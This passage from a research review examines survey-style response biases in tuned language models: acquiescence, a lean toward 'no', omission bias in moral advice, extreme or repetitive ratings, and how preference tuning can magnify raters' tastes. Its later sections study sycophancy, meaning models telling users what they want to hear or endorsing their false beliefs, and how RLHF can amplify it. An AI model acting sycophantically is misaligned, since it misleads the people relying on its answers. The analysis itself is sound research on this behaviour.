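Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that chat models react less to this kind of wording than base models do. That is true in that all three base models shifted significantly and only one chat model did. But the 13B base model shifted away from the suggested answer, so its chat version is closer to yes-saying despite its smaller shift. At 70B, the chat model followed the suggestion more than the base model did. The other tuned models also moved toward "yes": GPT-3.5 Turbo by 5.5 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct by 6.5, and Solar, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B, by 18.5.

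The two smaller chat models could have responded to the wording despite their small average changes. For the 7B chat model, the published p-values imply that the changes on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 33 points, compared with 11 for its base model. The chat model's answers changed a lot, but in both directions, so the changes nearly canceled out.

Some of these shifts may have little to do with leading wording. The researchers also added spelling mistakes to the questions, which should not change anyone's opinion, by replacing letters, swapping neighboring ones, or scrambling the inside of each word. Among the cases where both the base and chat models reacted significantly, the chat model reacted more in 21 of 27, and its effects were 68% larger on average. (The 2023 preprint by Tjuatja and colleagues gave 23 of 29 cases and 81%.) Scrambled letters cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's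 choice of the first answer by 29 points, about five times the 5.5-point effect of the leading wording, so the smaller shift is weak evidence of acquiescence.

The 70B models are the exception. On the acquiescence questions, spelling mistakes had no significant effect on Llama 2 70B, its chat version or Solar, so their shifts toward "yes" do seem to come from the leading wording. A question's wording affects people more when they are unsure of their answer. The chat model also showed this pattern, with larger shifts on questions where its answers were more divided (a correlation of 0.45), but the base model did not. These results are the best evidence that tuning can increase yes-saying, but they come from one old base model, and the paper doesn't test whether the difference between 7.3 and 11.1 is significant.

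The base models' figures also may not represent how those models would respond to a prompt that suited them better. Tjuatja and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and kept only replies that began with a valid option letter. Llama 2 7B needed about 70 batches of 100 attempts to produce 50 valid answers, so under 1% of its replies were used. Llama 2 70B needed about 22 batches, and its chat version needed two.

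### Allowing and forbidding

The same dataset contains another test of yes-saying, which the paper treats as a separate bias. In forty pairs of questions, one version asks whether something is acceptable or should be allowed, and the other asks whether it should be forbidden. Survey researchers use such pairs because people are more willing to say "no" to allowing something than "yes" to forbidding it. The pairs also work roughly like forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A respondent with a settled view should say "yes" to one version and "no" to the other, so about half the answers across both versions should be "yes".

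The paper reports the percentage who said "no" to allowing minus the percentage who said "yes" to forbidding. If D is that difference, then

average share of "yes" answers = (100 − D) / 2

For Llama 2 7B, D is −60, so the model answered "yes" about 80% of the time. The other models' results convert in the same way:

| Llama 2 size | "Yes" answers, base model | "Yes" answers, chat model |
|---|---|---|
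| 7B | 80% | 54% |
| 13B | 78% | 54% |
| 70B | 71% | 48% |

All three base models leaned strongly toward "yes", and the lean almost disappeared in the chat models. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned the other way, with only 37% "yes" answers. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that tuning makes models say yes more, though not all of the pairs are exact opposites. "Yes" was also always option A, so tuning may have removed a preference for that letter rather than for agreement. The leading questions avoid this problem because the suggested answer was option A in both versions.

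### A lean toward rejecting the statement

"Wouldn't you agree" is an awkward way to test for acquiescence, because "yes" and "no" are both ambiguous replies to a negative question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, raised this objection and ran a larger test with simpler wording. It covered five tuned models and nine classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish, all using legal documents. Braun asked each question in five ways:

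- as a plain choice ("What kind of clause is this?", with the options "valid" and "void")
- as a yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?")
- with "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- with "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- with "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

That made about 38,000 prompts for each model. If models acquiesced like people, they would answer "yes" to "Is this clause valid?" more often than they chose "valid" in the plain version. In English, all five did the opposite, and answers equivalent to "void" rose by between 31% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 203% (Mistral Small). Braun cites an estimated acquiescence effect in people of around 10% in the other direction.

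Braun concludes that the models are biased toward the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement, because they seemed to say "no" more often even when asked whether they disagreed. But that calculation uses the wrong baseline. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with the number of "valid" answers in the plain version. All five models gave fewer "no" answers than that. The next table shows the answers that reject the statement, however the question is worded, as a share of the 3,394 English questions.

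| Model | Plain choice: second option | "Is this...?": no | "Do you agree...?": no | "Do you disagree...?": yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

Every model rejected the statement more often with all three of these wordings than with the plain choice. So the models seem to lean toward disagreeing with a statement in the question, rather than toward the word "no" itself.

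Four of the five models may lean slightly toward the word "yes". A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly half of the "agree" and "disagree" questions taken together. These four did so 60 to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. The prompts always listed "yes" before "no", so the models may have preferred whichever option came first, or they may have had trouble with the word "disagree". In either case, the lean toward "yes" was weaker than the tendency to reject the statement.

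These questions also have correct answers, unlike most survey questions, and some of the extra rejections were correct. Mistral Small gave 181% more correct "no" answers and 49% more incorrect ones in the yes/no version than in the plain choice. For Llama 3.3 70B, the increases were 20% and 80%. Rejecting a false statement more often isn't a response bias, so the raw counts overstate the bias for some models.

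The pattern did not hold in the other languages. In German, the yes/no wording raised Mistral Small's rejections by 220% but lowered GPT-4o's by 24%. In Polish, it raised Gemma's from 144 to 916 and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 29%. The study shows that these tuned models don't acquiesce as people do, but it can't show whether tuning is the reason, because Braun did not test base models.

### Saying no in moral dilemmas

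Evidence that tuning can create a lean toward "no" comes from a study of moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 285 Americans and four tuned models 13 moral dilemmas, on topics such as medically assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1.

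In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias. In the other problems, the models were more altruistic than people, which fits their tendency to give questionnaire answers that make them look good.

If every question asks whether to act, a preference for inaction looks the same as a preference for saying "no". The second study, with 474 new participants, therefore asked about the same choices in both directions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it instead of helping. A person who prefers to stay should say "no"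 to the first and "yes" to the second, but the models tended to say "no" to both.

The same kind of arithmetic used for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can separate the two biases. Suppose a model says "no" to 90% of questions about acting and to 60% of the reversed questions about not acting. It says "no" 75% of the time overall, 25 points above the 50% expected of a consistent respondent. It favors inaction in 90% of the first set and 40% of the second, or 65% on average, so it also has an omission bias of 15 points. A model that said "no" to every question would have the maximum bias toward "no" but no omission bias.

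The models showed both biases. People's answers stayed relatively stable across the different wordings and did not lean toward "no". According to the abstract of the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o did not share the other models' lean toward "no". In a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", the models again showed both biases and people showed neither.

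The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong lean toward "no", while the base model and Centaur did not. Centaur also went through a lot of further training, so its result suggests that the biases depend on what a model learns from that training and that further training alone isn't enough to produce them.

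The comparison doesn't rule out that the base model had trouble interpreting the dilemmas and answered close to 50–50. It would then show neither bias, and the chatbot's biases might appear only because it had learned to give definite answers. Centaur makes this explanation less likely because it learned to predict people's choices, but it too could be answering these dilemmas almost at random. All three models also come from the same family.

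Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behavior had caused the biases. The experiment supports attributing them to the chatbot training as a whole, but it can't separate the effects of people's judgments of the answers from those of the example answers that the model imitated. Of the two biases, only omission bias could be an exaggerated version of a human one, because the human participants did not lean toward "no".

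### The direction depends on the model

Not all tuned models lean toward "no" either. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short logic problems about words such as "probably" and "might". In one problem, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the model has to judge whether it is true that Savir might be there. They also asked the same questions in negated form ("Is it false that...?"), which reverses the correct answer. They then subtracted each model's accuracy when the correct answer was "no" from its accuracy when the correct answer was "yes". Scores can range from −1 for a model that always says "no" to +1 for one that always says "yes".

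Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and 14 toward "no", with scores from +0.84 to −0.66. Even models from the same developer and family differed:

| Qwen 3 model | Lean (positive means toward "yes") |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | +0.84 |
| 1.7B | +0.53 |
| 4B | −0.57 |
| 8B | +0.28 |
| 14B | −0.39 |
| 32B | −0.17 |

The sign should not change back and forth like this within one family if tuning reliably taught models to say "yes". The leans were generally smaller in the models that reasoned best. Nine models scored better than chance on both kinds of question, and seven of those leaned toward "no", including Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly toward "yes", at +0.10. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and the leans might shrink with it on.

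Meyer and colleagues found a similar mixture in personality questionnaires. They compared 56 tuned models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, giving the models each item in a fresh conversation. They then correlated respondents' averages on forward-keyed items with their averages on reverse-keyed ones. The correlation should be negative if respondents differ mainly in their traits, because those who agree more with forward items should agree less with reverse items, and positive if they differ mainly in their tendency to agree.

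For people, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. For models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81. Under the measurement model described earlier, which splits each answer into trait and bias, these correlations convert directly into shares:

share of differences due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was +0.68 among models and −0.82 among people, so bias accounts for 84% of the differences between models and 9% of the differences between people. Across all five traits, the shares are 81 to 90% for models and 9 to 16% for people. Five models answered every item with the same number, but leaving them out changed the result only moderately.

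These percentages don't show that models are nine times as biased as people. Suppose people's traits have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and their biases have a standard deviation of 0.25. Bias then accounts for about 11% of the differences. If a group of models had the same spread of biases but a standard deviation of only 0.1 for traits, bias would account for 86%. Models in the study did cluster near the midpoint on every trait, which raises the share due to bias.

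The absolute size of the bias is therefore more informative. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Open models were usually more biased than proprietary ones. Larger open models were slightly less biased than smaller ones, but the trend was not statistically significant for any trait.

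Some models were biased toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. Meyer and colleagues argue that this doesn't look like a product of tuning. They reason that if tuning taught models to agree, the bias should be mostly toward "yes", and if it taught them to give flattering answers, the effect would appear in the trait estimates instead of the bias.

This is a good argument against a strong push toward "yes" that all tuned models share, but tuning could still have other effects. Different developers' training could push models in different directions. Tuning could also move every model slightly toward "yes", and the results would still fall on both sides of zero if the models' starting points varied widely. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring each model's bias before and after tuning. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they tested no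 base models.

The measured bias may be a preference for certain numbers rather than for agreement. On these questionnaires a high number always means that the statement fits, so a model that favors the number 4 would appear to agree too readily. Reversing the whole scale doesn't solve this, because each number still has the same meaning throughout the questionnaire. The researchers suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items, which nobody had tried. A preference for certain numbers would more easily explain why models lean in both directions than a general tendency to agree or disagree would.

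### Agreeing with a statement and agreeing with a person

Chatbots have a reputation for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. This differs from acquiescence, the tendency to say "yes", because a sycophantic model will readily say "no" to a user who expects that answer. The reputation is therefore consistent with chatbots often failing to say "yes" on questionnaires.

Suppose a researcher gives a model a set of statements, half of them the opposites of the others. An unbiased model should agree with 50%. This one agrees with 45% when the user gives no opinion, 80% when the user endorses the statement and 15% when the user rejects it. The model leans slightly toward "no" by the usual test for acquiescence, but it's extremely sycophantic, because the user's opinion shifts its agreement rate by 65 points. Researchers would miss this sycophancy if their prompts never included a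 user's opinion.

Tuning could easily increase sycophancy without increasing acquiescence. If raters favor replies that support the user's view, preference tuning can teach the model to support it too. But a questionnaire item like "I keep my cool" isn't a view the user has stated, so this training gives the model no particular reason to agree with it. Chatbots also learn to correct false claims and refuse risky requests, which might make them more likely to say "no" when there is no user opinion to follow, though none of the studies here tested this.

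So the results from Braun and from Meyer and colleagues are evidence only about acquiescence. The leading questions that Tjuatja and colleagues used measure acquiescence and sycophancy together, so the larger shift in Llama 2 70B's chat version could come from sycophancy, even if the model has become no more likely to agree with statements in general.

More recently, Hasan and colleagues tested leading wording by comparing "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?" Read literally, the two questions have the same answer, but the second can sound like an invitation to agree. Of the 29 models, 22 answered "yes" more often to the second. The share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 10% to 66% for Claude Opus 4.7, even though Opus leaned toward "no" overall.

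A simpler explanation than sycophancy fits these results well. People often use "Is it not correct that...?" to mean "It's correct, isn't it?", and a model that reads it that way can honestly answer "yes" whenever the conclusion is correct. If the Claude models ignored the "not" and answered as they did to the ordinary affirmative questions, Sonnet would say "yes" about 82% of the time and Opus about 69%. Both figures are within three points of the actual rates. The wording seems to have changed how the models understood the question, and there is little sign that they gave up their own answer to please the questioner.

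## Do tuned models choose more extreme answers?

Some tuned models often choose the end points of a rating scale and others almost never do, and the same model can behave differently on different questionnaires. Studies more consistently find that tuned models vary their answers much less than people do. Researchers sometimes call this extremity too, and they also use the term when a model's average answers overstate the differences between questions or between groups of people. One small study found overstated differences between questions, while a larger one found that differences between groups were mostly about the right size. None of the studies below compares how often tuned models and their base models choose end points, so they can't show whether tuning changes this rate.

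### Three findings under one name

Suppose 100 people rate the statement "I enjoy meetings" from 1 to 5. Twenty choose 1, 35 choose 2, 25 choose 3, 15 choose 4 and five choose 5. For "I enjoy lunch breaks", the counts are reversed. A researcher then asks two models to rate each statement 100 times. The first model is repetitive and always answers 2 for meetings and 4 for lunch breaks. The second is polarized and answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half for both statements.

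| | People | Repetitive model | Polarized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-point answers | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Standard deviation of answers to each statement | 1.1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Average for meetings | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Average for lunch breaks | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Difference between the averages | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Only the polarized model has an extremity bias as survey researchers define it. The repetitive model never chooses an end point, but it still doubles the difference between the two statements because it always gives people's most common answer. People's averages are closer to the middle because they include answers from people who disagree with the majority, which the repetitive model never gives. A model whose answers vary too little will therefore often overstate differences too, and you can't tell from its averages alone whether it also favors the end points.

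### End points on some questionnaires, midpoints on others

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) make the most direct comparison with people in *Probable but Not Valid*. They used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees rated 68 items about their work, mostly on five-point scales and the rest on seven-point scales. They gave 47 language models profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education, job level and sector, and had each model fill in the survey as each person. The employees chose an end point of the scale in 27.0% of their answers, but GPT-5.4-mini did so in 2.4%. The models also chose the midpoint at least as often as people did.

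The figure for GPT-5.4-mini may be unusually low. Only 20% of the variation in its answers was among answers to the same item, compared with a median of 53% for the 47 models and 81% for the people. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer to an item will rarely choose an end point unless the typical answer is an end point.

The results are very different for moral dilemmas. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight tuned models 78 dilemmas to answer on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). The most likely answer was a 1 or a 7 in 63% of the dilemmas for GPT-5.4 and 62% for Qwen-3.7-Max. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's most likely answers were spread evenly across the seven positions, which implies a 1 or a 7 in about 29% of the dilemmas.

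Both studies tested GPT-5.4-mini. It almost never chose end points when playing Lithuanian employees. When giving its own verdict on the dilemmas, however, it was one of four models that Wang and Koch single out for often choosing end points with high confidence. The two tasks differ in topic, language, scale and role, so it isn't clear which difference matters. The dilemma results also lack a human end-point rate for comparison. People might often choose 1 or 7 too when asked to pick a side, in which case the models would not be exaggerating.

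Two models may favor the middle. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each. They compared each model's most common answers with those of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. As a check on response style, they measured how far each respondent's answers typically were from the midpoint, and whether this was related to how closely the model agreed with that respondent. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, agreement was clearly lower with more extreme respondents, which Wightman and colleagues interpret as a sign that these models favor middle answers. (This is the account in the paper's appendix. The main text names Claude Opus 4.7 instead of 4.6, so it is uncertain which Claude model the finding applies to.)

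This evidence is indirect, because a model can agree more with moderate respondents without preferring middle answers. On a five-point scale, a model that answered at random would be, on average, 1.2 points from a respondent who chose 3 and 2.0 points from one who chose 1. The two models do stand out from the other eight, but counting middle answers would be a better test.

### Strong answers that cancel out

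A model can average near the midpoint and still choose the ends of the scale. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small tuned models 360 short scenarios involving a man and a woman, or a boy and a girl. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind after a math class, and the model rates its agreement with "The boy is bad at math". Half of the scenarios don't contain enough information to judge such a statement, so the sensible answer in those is around the midpoint.

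The next table covers those ambiguous scenarios. Net bias runs from −100% (always against the stereotype) to +100% (always in line with it). An answer counts as strong if it is more than 60% of the way from the midpoint to either end of the scale. On a five-point scale, only the two end points meet that threshold.

| Model | Net bias | Strong answers in line with the stereotype | Answers around the midpoint |
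|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.1% | 24.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.5% | 22.3% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B | +2.8% | 34.7% | 21.8% |

Gemma's net bias is almost zero because its strong answers against the stereotype offset equally strong answers in line with it. Together, these strong answers make up roughly half of all its answers. Two of the study's ten scales had only two points, so every answer on them was an end point. If the totals include those scales, they overstate how often the models chose a strong answer when a milder one was available.

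These models could score as strongly stereotyped in both directions even if they treated boys and girls identically. Suppose a model strongly disagrees with both "The girl is bad at math" and "The boy is bad at math" because the scenario supports neither. Rejecting the statement about the girl counts as −1, against the stereotype, and rejecting the one about the boy counts as +1, in line with it. The net bias is zero, but half of the answers count as strongly stereotyped. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that strong disagreement may be a way of rejecting an unanswerable statement. This explanation is plausible because Braun's tuned models also tended to reject statements. The answers are still at the end points of the scale, but they may be weak evidence of how the models view boys and girls.

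Chapala and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B also favored both ends of the response scale when it answered political surveys as American respondents.

### Answers that barely vary

In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models with American opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* and reported tuned models that put nearly all their probability on one opinion. Newer models differ widely in this respect. The European values study shows how often each model gave the same answer in all 20 attempts:

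| Model | Questions with 20 identical answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 36% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 15% |

Mistral Large and the two Claude Opus models gave the most repetitive answers, and are also the ones Wightman and colleagues suspect of favoring middle answers. They may be real examples of the repetitive model described above. DeepSeek V4, by contrast, gave something other than its most common answer about a quarter of the time.

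The moral dilemmas show even more clearly that repeating a favorite answer is separate from choosing the end points of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its favorite answer 98% of the time, but its favorites were spread evenly over the scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the most favorites at the end points but gave them a probability of only about 69%, the lowest of the eight models. A study that reported only repetition would therefore rank these two models in the opposite order from one that reported only end-point use.

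A person who answered the same question 20 times would mostly repeat themselves, so a model that does this isn't necessarily at fault. The repetition becomes a problem when researchers treat the repeated answers as different people, or as a measure of how uncertain the model should be. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models answer a survey 20 times for each of 30 employees. They measured the spread of answers as entropy, which can be converted into a number of equally likely options. The models' repeated answers had a median entropy of 0.32, or about 1.4 options, while the other employees' answers had an entropy of 1.36, or about 3.9 options.

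These profiles revealed too little about each person to justify a narrow range of answers. A statistical model fitted to real employees used the profiles to predict a person's answers, and its forecasts were only 1.0% better than forecasts based on how often other employees chose each option. The language models should therefore have spread their answers almost as widely as the whole workforce did. Instead, their repeated answers were a median of 57% worse as forecasts than those frequencies. For all 31 language models, the combined answers for everyone predicted a person's answers better than the answers given for that person.

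Some of the narrowness may come from how researchers ask. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) describes the narrowness as a consistent limitation of studies that ask models directly for a number. Researchers can instead have the model answer in its own words and then find the point on the scale closest in meaning. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite this method as giving more realistic ratings.

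They also tested 14 "decision models", a new class of language model that returns a probability for every point on the scale instead of writing an answer. These probabilities had a median entropy of 1.37, almost the same as that of people's answers. But the results looked much less human when the researchers took the average of each set of probabilities and rounded it to a single answer. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the distance from people's answers was between 0.04 and 0.16 for the averaged probabilities and between 0.22 and 0.41 for the rounded answers. Rounding to a single answer can therefore hide a realistic range of opinion that the model does represent.

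### Differences that look too large

The main evidence that models overstate differences between items comes from *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used interviews with 19 staff members at after-school programs in the southeastern United States, who also rated 15 questionnaire items on reasons for exercising from 1 to 6. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered the questionnaire as each staff member. The prompts included the interview, demographic details, both or neither, and the researchers ran each version at temperatures of 0 and 0.5.

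Across these conditions, the models tended to give even lower ratings to the seven items that staff rated low, and even higher ratings to the eight that staff rated high. Their answers also varied much less than the staff's in every condition. Including the interview increased the variation for GPT and Claude, but not to the human level. (The low temperatures will have contributed to this, especially in the prompts with no personal information, which were identical for all 19 people.)

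Zhang and colleagues call the models' answers more extreme, but they compared averages and variances rather than counting how often the models chose 1 or 6. The example of the repetitive model shows that averages can move apart even when a model never chooses either number. The pattern also appeared when the prompt contained only the research background and the questionnaire, so misreading the interviews can't be the whole explanation.

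Social desirability bias could also explain this result. The seven low-rated items describe exercising because of guilt or pressure from other people, such as "I feel like a failure when I haven't exercised in a while". The eight high-rated items mostly describe valuing or enjoying exercise. Rejecting the first group and endorsing the second makes a person look healthy and self-motivated, so a model that favors flattering answers could produce the same result without any extremity bias. Separating the two explanations would require items where the most common human answer is unflattering.

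The Lithuanian survey provides a larger test of differences between groups of people. The researchers changed one detail in each profile, such as whether the person was a manager, and measured how far the model's scores moved. The table gives the median shift for 37 text-generating models and the difference between the real groups, both in human SDs.

| Detail changed | Models' shift | Difference between real groups |
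|---|---|---|
| Managerial or non-managerial job | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The typical model did not exaggerate any of these differences. The job-level comparison is the most reliable, because the education figure depends on just 15 people with secondary education and the gender difference among real employees was not statistically significant.

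The same results can look exaggerated in a different unit. An earlier analysis of these models divided each average shift by how much the shift varied between profiles. On that measure, the median for job level is 1.05 instead of 0.47. Suppose one model raises scores by an average of 0.2 human SD with a spread of 0.1 between profiles, and another raises them by 0.4 with a spread of 0.8. The first model gets a value of 2.0 and the second gets 0.5, even though the second model's average shift is twice as large. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn against comparing models on this measure because a model can appear to exaggerate group differences when its shifts simply vary little between profiles. This is a good reason to report shifts in human SDs.

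### Which models show which pattern?

The evidence supports different findings for different models, and sometimes only on particular tasks:

| Finding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent end-point answers | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 on moral dilemmas; Llama 3.1 70B on political questions; three small models on stereotypes | GPT-5.4-mini on a workplace survey; less directly, Mistral Large and a Claude Opus model on European values |
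| Little variation between repeated answers | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5; the typical model among 31 on a workplace survey | DeepSeek V4 on European values; decision models, before rounding |
| Overstated differences | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between questionnaire items | The typical model among 37, between groups of employees |

Only some of the evidence in the table compares models with people, and none of it compares a tuned model with its own base model. A brief search found no study that directly compares how tuned and base models use the end points of rating scales. The closest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who found that tuned models varied their answers on personality tests less than their base models did, but this result is about variation rather than use of end points.

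Such a comparison would need to allow for base models that don't understand the questionnaire. A model that answered at random would choose an end point 40% of the time on a five-point scale and 29% of the time on a seven-point one. For the mixture of scales in the Lithuanian survey, that comes to about 37%, well above the employees' 27%. If tuning taught such a model to answer sensibly, its end-point use could fall without any change in its response style. If a base model already favored the midpoint, its end-point use could rise instead. A convincing test would therefore start with base models that can clearly tell the items apart, and compare their full distributions of answers with those of their tuned versions and of people.

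## Could training magnify the tastes of human raters?

In theory, training could easily magnify raters' tastes. Under the standard mathematics of preference tuning, a kind of answer that 55% of raters favor can become the answer a model gives almost 90% of the time. Raters seem to favor replies that support the user, but the preference is modest, varies between datasets and is often justified. The biggest gap in the explanation is that none of the studies below shows that raters' tastes in chat replies carry over to a model's answers on a questionnaire.

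### How a slight taste becomes a strong habit

Take a prompt with two equally good answers, A and B. Raters prefer A with probability p, perhaps because it sounds warmer. The formula for raters' choices given earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two reward scores into a probability. Solving it for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction is the odds that a rater prefers A. If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward difference is about 1.39. If 55% do, the difference is about 0.20.

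Training then maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty. The exact solution behind DPO, given earlier, ties the same reward difference to the model's own probabilities:

r(A) − r(B) = β × log(tuned odds of A / starting odds of A)

Here the odds of A are the model's probability of giving A divided by its probability of giving B. Since both equations describe the same reward difference,

tuned odds of A = starting odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

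Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result for RLHF and DPO. They note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

The next table shows how often the tuned model gives answer A if it started out giving each answer half the time.

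| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the model matches the raters. At β = 0.1, the model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the 10th power. If 80% of raters agree, odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to 1. If 55% agree, odds of 1.22 to 1 become about 7.4 to 1.

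Suppose the base model has copied a human bias and gives answer A 70% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer A, the tuned model gives it about 95% of the time at β = 0.1, which is more often than either people or the base model. If only 45% prefer A, the share falls to 24%. The direction of the change therefore depends on which answer raters prefer, not on which one the base model favored.

Under this explanation, the share stays at 70% if raters have no preference, whereas mode collapse could still raise it.

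A slight taste has a large effect only when raters otherwise find A and B about equally good. Suppose that A's warm tone raises its score by 0.2, but a mistake in A lowers it by 1. The net difference is −0.8, and at β = 0.1 training divides the odds of A by about 3,000. Raters might find opposite answers to personality items about equally good, since neither agreeing nor disagreeing with "I keep my cool" is obviously the better answer for a chatbot.

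### When there are many possible answers

A real prompt has many possible answers, and a warm one may also be longer, clearer or less accurate than a cold one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this case. The paper applies its results to a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but its main theorem covers any behavior. Its β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large value in the paper means strong optimization. The formulas below use this report's β.

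At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight of e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For any behavior,

change in its frequency = covariance of the behavior with the weight / average weight

Both the covariance and the average are over the answers that the starting model would write, so a behavior becomes more common if it tends to go with high weights among those answers. Raters might like warmth in general, but if the starting model's warm answers tend to be sloppy, training could make warmth rarer.

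If an answer either shows the behavior or doesn't, and the starting model shows it in a share s of its answers, the formula becomes

change = s × (1 − s) × (average weight with the behavior − average weight without it) / average weight of all answers

The product s × (1 − s) is largest when the starting model shows the behavior half the time, and close to zero when it nearly always or nearly never does. With a 55% taste and β = 0.1, a behavior that starts at 50% rises by 38 points, one that starts at 99% rises by less than a point, and one that starts at 1% rises by 6 points. Rater tastes should therefore have the largest effect on questions where the base model's answers are evenly split. Personality items may be among these, since Han and colleagues found that base models' answers to them varied more than tuned models' did.

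### Why winning most comparisons isn't enough

With many answers there is no longer a single p, so Shapira and colleagues define an average. They take every pair made up of one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log(p / (1 − p)), then average the results over all pairs. If the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the gap between the mean rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. A positive value means that weak optimization will increase agreement. (If the reward model only approximates those choices, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh its errors before the result is guaranteed.)

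Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative average. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are tactful and beat any correcting answer 60% of the time, for a log odds of 0.41. The other 10% are groveling and win only 1% of the time, for a log odds of −4.60. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average is

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

The rare but heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins, so very weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement.

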